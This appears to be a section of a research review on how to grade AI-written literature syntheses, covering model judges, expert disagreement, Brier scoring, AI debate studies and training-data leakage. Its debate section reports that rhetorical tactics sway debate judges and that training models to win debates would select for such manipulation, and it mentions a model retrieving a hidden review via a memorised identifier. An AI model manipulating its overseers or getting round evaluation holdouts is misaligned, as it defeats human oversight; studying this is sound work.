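The majority is not always right either. After ten trials, five of the eight reviewers would have recommended magnesium. A grader that followed them would have endorsed the treatment, but two much larger trials then found no benefit, although some of the reviewers would not accept that those trials settled the matter. Experts can also be wrong about plain facts. When working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of hidden claims correctly.

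Still, many users only need to know what a typical expert would think. A bank choosing a research system for its analysts wants reports that most of them will find useful. The alternative to a model judge is often one hired expert, who may have unusual tastes and will on average predict another expert's opinion less well than a good model judge does. For this purpose, results like these are evidence for automated grading.

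The reply is weaker if the user has to decide whether to give magnesium, because the more common view may not be the one the trials support. It is weaker still if the score is used to train a system, which could learn to favor the majority view even when the minority has the better argument.

### Raters who find two answers reasonable

A rater may find more than one answer reasonable, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A forced choice makes the rater pick one, so the answer counted so far as an expert's opinion may be only part of it. A response set contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

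Suppose that two panels of ten cardiologists mark whether a report gives ISIS-4 appropriate weight.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 6 | 2 |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 8, of whom 4 write "yes" and 4 write "no" |
| **Forced choices** | **6 yes, 4 no** | **6 yes, 4 no** |
| **Would accept "no"** | **4** | **8** |

The forms from the two panels look identical, but the experts in panel A hold opposing views, while most of those in panel B think the criterion allows either mark. A judge that answered "no" would contradict the majority in both panels, yet eight of the ten cardiologists in panel B would accept its answer.

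Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal the response sets unless the form has a separate option for each possible set, such as "both are reasonable". In their simulations, one rating per item on a form with complete options worked as well for selecting judges as three ratings per item on a form without them. Collecting fewer ratings would save a lot of money when experts need most of an hour to read three reports.

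Guerdan and colleagues then tested whether the difference affects which judge a developer would choose. They used online comments that people had rated for toxicity, with five language models as candidate judges. The usual approach picks the judge that most often matches the raters' most common answer. The researchers measured how often each judge would make the same decision as the raters about whether to block a comment, taking response sets into account. In their headline result, the judge chosen in the usual way performed 34% worse on this measure than the best one.

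That result depends on what share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share because the released data combine the two answers. When they assumed 30%, the usual approach picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched the raters' decision on 55% of comments, even though Mistral Small matched it on 84%. When they assumed 20% or less, the usual approach picked the best judge. Mistral Small's figure rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed share rose from zero to 40%, which suggests that it called nearly every comment toxic.

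The experiment therefore shows that the best choice of judge can depend on information missing from the recorded ratings. It does not show how often this happens, and rating toxicity is very different from synthesizing literature. The closest evidence for research reports is the follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, in which the deep experts called many of their differences with the model subjective. This suggests that response sets with two answers are also common when experts judge research reports.

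### Reviews written by people

In the four studies where judges did well, language models wrote all the texts. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included literature reviews written by people. The team recruited 105 researchers with experience writing AI papers, matched them to topics in their own areas, and showed them two anonymous reviews in random order. The researchers picked the better review on each of five criteria, or answered "tie" or "both bad", producing about 3,000 judgements.

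The experts preferred the human drafts, choosing the AI draft in only 208 (23.0%) of the 904 human-AI comparisons that had a winner. Zhao and colleagues then had a language model, Qwen3-235B, judge 500 of the pairs and compared it with a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Criterion | Judge with experts | Experts with each other | Two judges with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
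| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

The judge matched the experts on overall usefulness far less often than the experts matched each other, unlike in the four earlier studies. Results on the separate criteria are less clear. Zhao and colleagues write that experts were more consistent than judges on structure and research suggestions, but by their own figures the judge matched experts on research suggestions more often than experts matched each other.

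The figures for expert agreement are all multiples of 1/36, so they may come from as few as 36 comparisons. Even with a sample that small, the gap on overall usefulness is too large to be due to chance, but the gaps on structure and research suggestions could be. The judge also received half credit whenever an expert had not picked a winner, which pulls its figures towards 50%.

The two model judges agreed with each other more than either agreed with the experts and, on three criteria, more than the experts agreed among themselves. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share preferences, perhaps for fluent and well-formatted text. They did not test that explanation, which they could have done by, for example, rewriting the human drafts in a model's style.

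The conference summary of *LitReview Arena* concludes that automatic evaluators often disagree with expert researchers. In the rankings, almost all of the disagreement is about the human drafts. The experts ranked those drafts first out of ten for overall usefulness, while the automatic judge ranked them eighth. Without them, the judge and the experts put the nine AI systems in nearly the same order, with a Spearman's correlation (a measure of how closely two rankings match) of 0.97. With the human drafts included, the correlation is 0.64 when calculated from the published ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, possibly because they used only the 500 pairs that the judge saw.

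The two rankings of AI systems differ only in the order of two pairs of neighbouring systems. In both pairs, the judge, a Qwen model, ranked a Qwen system higher than the experts did, but the experts' ratings of the two systems were close enough that this could be a coincidence.

Developers could therefore have used this judge to rank AI systems, even though it was right about single pairs only around 60% of the time. If they had used it to check whether AI reviews are as good as human ones, they would have got the wrong answer. The judge could also fail to detect an AI system's improvement if the system improved by writing more like the human experts.

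Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by showing it experts' decisions on similar reviews, along with research suggestions from human drafts. This version, LitJudge, raised the correlation with the experts' ranking on overall usefulness from 0.467 to 0.792. Since the human drafts caused most of the original mismatch, much of the gain may have come from ranking them higher. The judge may have learned what experts value in those drafts, or it may have learned only to recognise signs of human writing. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge trained on existing preferences could favour mainstream academic styles and discourage unconventional but valuable syntheses.

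### Matching an average rating

*DRBench Pro* reports some of the highest agreement between a grader and human experts on deep research reports. Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports, from six systems on 12 topics, for breadth, depth and overall quality. For each topic, they ranked the six reports by the experts' average rating and compared that ranking with the grader's. Spearman's correlation was 0.833 for overall quality, 0.813 for depth and 0.777 for breadth.

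The grader checks each report against facts and relationships drawn from linked Wikipedia articles. It gives more credit for a chain of related facts than for the same number of scattered ones. Counting facts alone would have given a correlation of 0.597 for overall quality, so giving credit for connections helped a great deal.

These correlations are not comparable with the 0.25 that Hwang and colleagues found for single reports, partly because the average of three experts' ratings is easier to match than one expert's rating. Averaging cancels out some of the experts' individual quirks. Suppose each expert's rating combines a shared view with independent noise, and two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5. A grader that captured the shared view perfectly would correlate at 0.71 with one expert and 0.87 with the average of three.

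The task also differs. Wikipedia links are a reasonable guide to what a broad report on a topic should mention, and experts can agree on whether a report mentions it. On 3,695 such criteria, the labels from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were close to the human ones, with an F1 score of 0.893 averaged over the two labels. Allowing "partially satisfied" as a third label lowered this to 0.806. The criteria do not cover whether a report weighs conflicting studies well.

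The average of expert ratings is a sensible target if the experts share a view and their ratings differ only by noise. If two cardiologists give a report on magnesium 9 out of 10 and a third gives it 2 because of how it treats ISIS-4, the average is 6.7. A grader that predicted 6.7 would match the target exactly, although no cardiologist gave a rating near it.

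## Grading methods that preserve disagreement

Averaging experts' ratings can hide a dispute between them. A grader can keep the dispute visible by scoring the report against the spread of expert opinion, or by having two models argue opposite sides before a judge. It can also wait for new evidence and score the report against that.

### Scoring against the distribution of expert views

Even when experts disagree about magnesium, there is a fact about how many of them hold each view. A grader can test whether a report describes that split correctly:

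1. Define who counts as an expert on the question.
2. Ask those experts, or a random sample of them, which conclusion they hold.
3. Find the split that the report states.
4. Compare the two with a strictly proper scoring rule.

Under a strictly proper rule, as *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) explains, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. One such rule is the Brier score:

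Brier score = (q − y)²

Here q is the share of experts who hold a conclusion, according to the report, and y is 1 if a randomly picked expert holds it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that 70% of experts think magnesium does not reduce deaths, but a report puts the split at 90 to 10. Its expected score is:

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

A report that correctly stated 70 to 30 would score 0.21, the best possible score given how the experts are split. The extra 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. The table compares the Brier score with absolute error, which is the distance between q and y and is not a proper scoring rule.

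| Split that the report states | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 70 to 30 (correct) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With absolute error, the best strategy is to claim that everyone agrees. Counting how often a grader matches individual experts creates the same incentive. The Brier score penalises an exaggerated consensus and false balance equally if both are wrong by the same amount.

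The evidence for this approach comes mostly from surveys of the general public. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), language models matched the spread of answers in a US survey much more closely when prompted for a distribution (a distance of 0.011 to 0.023 from the real one) than when prompted for a single answer (0.056 to 0.090). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes which help a model match individuals can make its overall distribution less accurate. Tuning a grader to agree with individual experts may therefore make it worse at representing how experts are divided. Neither result shows that a model can describe a split among specialists, whose views may appear in only a few papers.

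Small panels also make the score less reliable. If seven of ten experts hold a conclusion, the true share could plausibly be from 35% to 93%, so a grader cannot rule out a report's claim of 90%. With 70 out of 100, the range is about 60% to 79%. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by giving full marks to any stated distribution that is statistically indistinguishable from the sampled one. Reports also tend to use "most experts" instead of a number, so a grader would have to decide whether that means 55% or 90%.

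### Who counts as an expert

Developers define "expert" very differently. *SurveyLens* (2026) accepted people who held a PhD in the field or were completing one. Shrier and colleagues, in the magnesium experiment, wanted researchers who had published meta-analyses. The definition can determine what level of support a grader should treat as correct. At the end of the magnesium experiment, four of the eight reviewers would have recommended magnesium, but neither of the two cardiologists would. The correct level of support is therefore 50% if the whole panel counts as expert, 0% if only the cardiologists do, and 67% if only the other six do.

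A panel could reasonably consist of cardiologists, who know how the heart responds to treatment, or specialists in meta-analysis, who know how pooled results go wrong. If the dispute is partly about which kind of knowledge matters more, choosing the panel means taking a side. Counting publications would not avoid this problem, because a single research group produced three of the seven vitamin D meta-analyses and would get three votes.

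*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a distribution of ratings is a meaningful standard only if the raters match the people who will use the system and their ratings are free of error. It also covers weighting the views of different groups, and describes the choice of weights as dependent on values. A developer can publish several distributions, one for each defensible panel of raters, and show how much the score changes between them. Adding a survey option for experts who find both conclusions reasonable would also help.

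The experts may also be wrong as a group. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) examined prediction markets in which scientists bet on whether 70 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The markets seemed too optimistic, though the evidence was only suggestive (p = 0.084). Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.220, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. A report that described the scientists' opinions perfectly would have repeated any error they shared.

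Nor does the score cover reasoning. A report could copy the split from a published survey without explaining why anyone holds the minority view.

### Letting two models argue before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to improve the human judgements used to train AI systems. Two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for its flaws. To grade a report on magnesium, one model could argue that the report gives ISIS-4 too little weight, and the other that it does not.

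Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each session went as follows:

1. The judge read a claim, marked it true or false, and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, argued that it was true and that it was false.
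3. Over three rounds, the judge could question either side.
4. The judge gave a final answer and a new confidence rating.

In a comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
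| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate clearly beat the adviser overall. Among sceptical judges, the difference of 4.7 points could easily have been chance.

The single adviser is a weak comparison for debate, however, because a real adviser would probably be right more than half the time. The published figures imply that judges chose the correct answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for it, and in 37% when the adviser argued against it. If judges had responded in the same way to an adviser who was right about 70% of the time, they would have been as accurate as they were with debate.

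The judges' confidence was also still a poor indicator of whether they were right. Its Brier score was 0.335 after advice and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Language models that judged the debates were right 69.8% of the time with no further instructions, about the same as people, and 78.5% when they imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

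Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could mislead the judge of a debate. Language models debated which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, using early framing, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. In some debates they rewrote the arguments of the side accusing the culprit, and in others those of the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

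The tactics moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the other. Ordinary rhetoric might therefore have less effect, but training a model to win debates would also select for tactics that work.

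Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This looks like a larger problem than the rhetoric, but there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version, so the gap may have arisen because two of the stories were easier.

The two experiments are compatible, because debate can help judges on average and still reward manipulation, and Liu and colleagues did not compare debate with any other kind of help. Some of their results suggest ways to improve debate. People who correctly identified which side was using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Those whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. More careful people may be more likely both to focus on evidence and to judge correctly, so it is not clear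 that instructing judges to look for evidence would have the same effect.

Both experiments used questions with known answers. The COVID-19 claims were controversial among the public, but experts had checked the labels against journal articles, and each detective story had a culprit. Researchers can therefore measure whether a judge moves towards the truth on a question such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They can't measure this for magnesium if experts dispute the answer. Liu and colleagues caution that the effects may differ in scientific debates.

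A single verdict would also hide the disagreement the debate had brought out. One alternative is to keep the transcript and record which objections went unanswered, much as audit-then-score keeps the reasons for each label. For example, the record might show that a defender could not explain why the report ignores ISIS-4. A competent judge would still have to weigh the stronger arguments. The magnesium reviewers stayed divided after reading every trial, and a debate might not have changed that.

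### Scoring against later evidence

The third method treats a synthesis as a forecast. The developer gives the system only the literature up to a certain date, asks for a conclusion with a probability, and then scores that probability against the result of a large trial or replication published afterwards.

Suppose that in 1994 one report gave magnesium an 80% chance of reducing deaths in a large trial, and another gave it 40%. If ISIS-4 counts as a failure, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16. If the reports had given the same probabilities for streptokinase, where the large trials confirmed the benefit, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.36. Averaged over both treatments, the scores are 0.34 and 0.26, and answering 50% for each would have scored 0.25. One outcome is very weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning, so the method needs many questions.

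*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests part of this procedure. Vivalt had language models predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' published plans. She tested GPT-6 Astra on 862 results from 21 papers that appeared after the model's training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a simple guess based on the average effect in the other papers. This is good evidence that models can predict results they have not seen, but the models worked from each study's plan, not from a conflicting literature.

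Forecasts of replications are closer to the task. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 studies that other researchers had already repeated, nine of them successfully. The best model reached an F1 score of 77%, but predicting success every time would score 78% if F1 counts successful replications as the positive class. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) used 30 replications whose results were still unpublished. Markets that combined people and trained algorithms usually did at least as well as algorithms alone, although each field had only five studies.

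Other benchmarks restrict what a system can read but score it against a published review. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) hid Cochrane reviews and anything published after them. The best system then reached an F1 of 0.337 against the reviewers' conclusions. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) did something similar with four open-weight models, and average scores fell from 0.839–0.895 to 0.320–0.570.

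Some of the low scores may not reflect bad reasoning. In a sample of 17 failed answers from Gumus's restricted condition, ten expressed less certainty than the review but faithfully reported the evidence available to the system. Reviews whose conclusions have changed would make better test questions, because a system cannot score well on them by repeating the earlier version. Of the 29 questions where Gumus could compare the two versions, 11 had a new conclusion.

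### Training-data leakage

A test on past literature fails if the model's training data covers what happened next. Every current model's training data probably includes material about ISIS-4, and according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not work.

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models about 675 cancer trials to measure how much they knew. Given only a trial's design, without its title or registry number, the models returned the exact registry number for 43 to 69% of trials. They also predicted which trials would run to completion. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked a completed trial above a stopped one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On trials that ended after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, the figure was 72%.

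Memory could explain the drop, but the newer trials may also have been harder to predict. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove that comparing scores before and after a cutoff cannot separate leaked answers from a model's legitimate knowledge of recent events. Four of the five models they tested failed the usual before-and-after check even though every question was resolved after the models' training ended.

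Even a partial memory of the result can distort the score. Suppose a model with no memory of ISIS-4 would give magnesium a 60% chance of working, for a Brier score of 0.36 given the trial's result. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the true outcome, the forecast falls to 30% and the score to 0.09. That improvement is three-quarters of what the model would gain from knowing the result.

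Later information can also enter through the material the developer supplies. Trial registries replace the planned number of patients with the actual number, which is often much lower if the trial stopped early. Fezzi found that the ratio of these two numbers predicted completion better than a standard statistical model using all the recorded design features. Search engines have a similar problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "wuhan" limited to articles from before the pandemic prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology. Jung and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had used a memorised identifier to retrieve a review they had hidden.

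### Delay and disputes that no later study settles

The safest way to avoid leakage is to test a system against results that do not exist yet, but those can take years to appear, and by then developers will have replaced the system. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) generated questions about the atmospheres of distant planets from evidence published before 2021, and studies published up to 2026 had answered only two of them. Researchers also choose which questions to study, so the ones with later results may not be typical.

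A later study isn't automatically right either. Supporters of magnesium could reply that ISIS-4 started treatment too late to test their claim. In psychology, *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* discusses 15 effects for which meta-analyses gave estimates about three times as large as those from multi-laboratory replications. Some researchers conclude that meta-analysis is unreliable, but the article argues that both methods are informative. A grader that treats the replication as correct takes a side in that debate.

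A system could also score well by applying a general rule. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 82 trials with at least 10,000 participants and found that smaller trials published earlier gave more favourable results. A system that always discounted early small trials might therefore predict many outcomes correctly without weighing the evidence on any particular treatment.

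Disputes over definitions or values, such as whether a trial of vitamin D with calcium is evidence about vitamin D, do not depend on a future result.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Why this may be hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against expert views | A defined group of experts and a survey of their conclusions | Each side may want a different group. |
| Debate | A judge who can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one | Competent judges may also disagree. |
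| Scoring against later evidence | A future result that both sides accept as a fair test | It may take years, or no study may be able to provide one. |

The methods can give the same report very different scores. After ten magnesium trials, five of the eight reviewers would have recommended the treatment. A report that put support at 63% would have matched the panel almost exactly, while one that put it at 10% would have scored badly. But if those figures had been forecasts that magnesium would reduce deaths in ISIS-4, the 10% report would have scored far better (0.01 against 0.40, where lower is better). A developer therefore has to decide whether a synthesis should describe what experts currently think or predict what later research will find.
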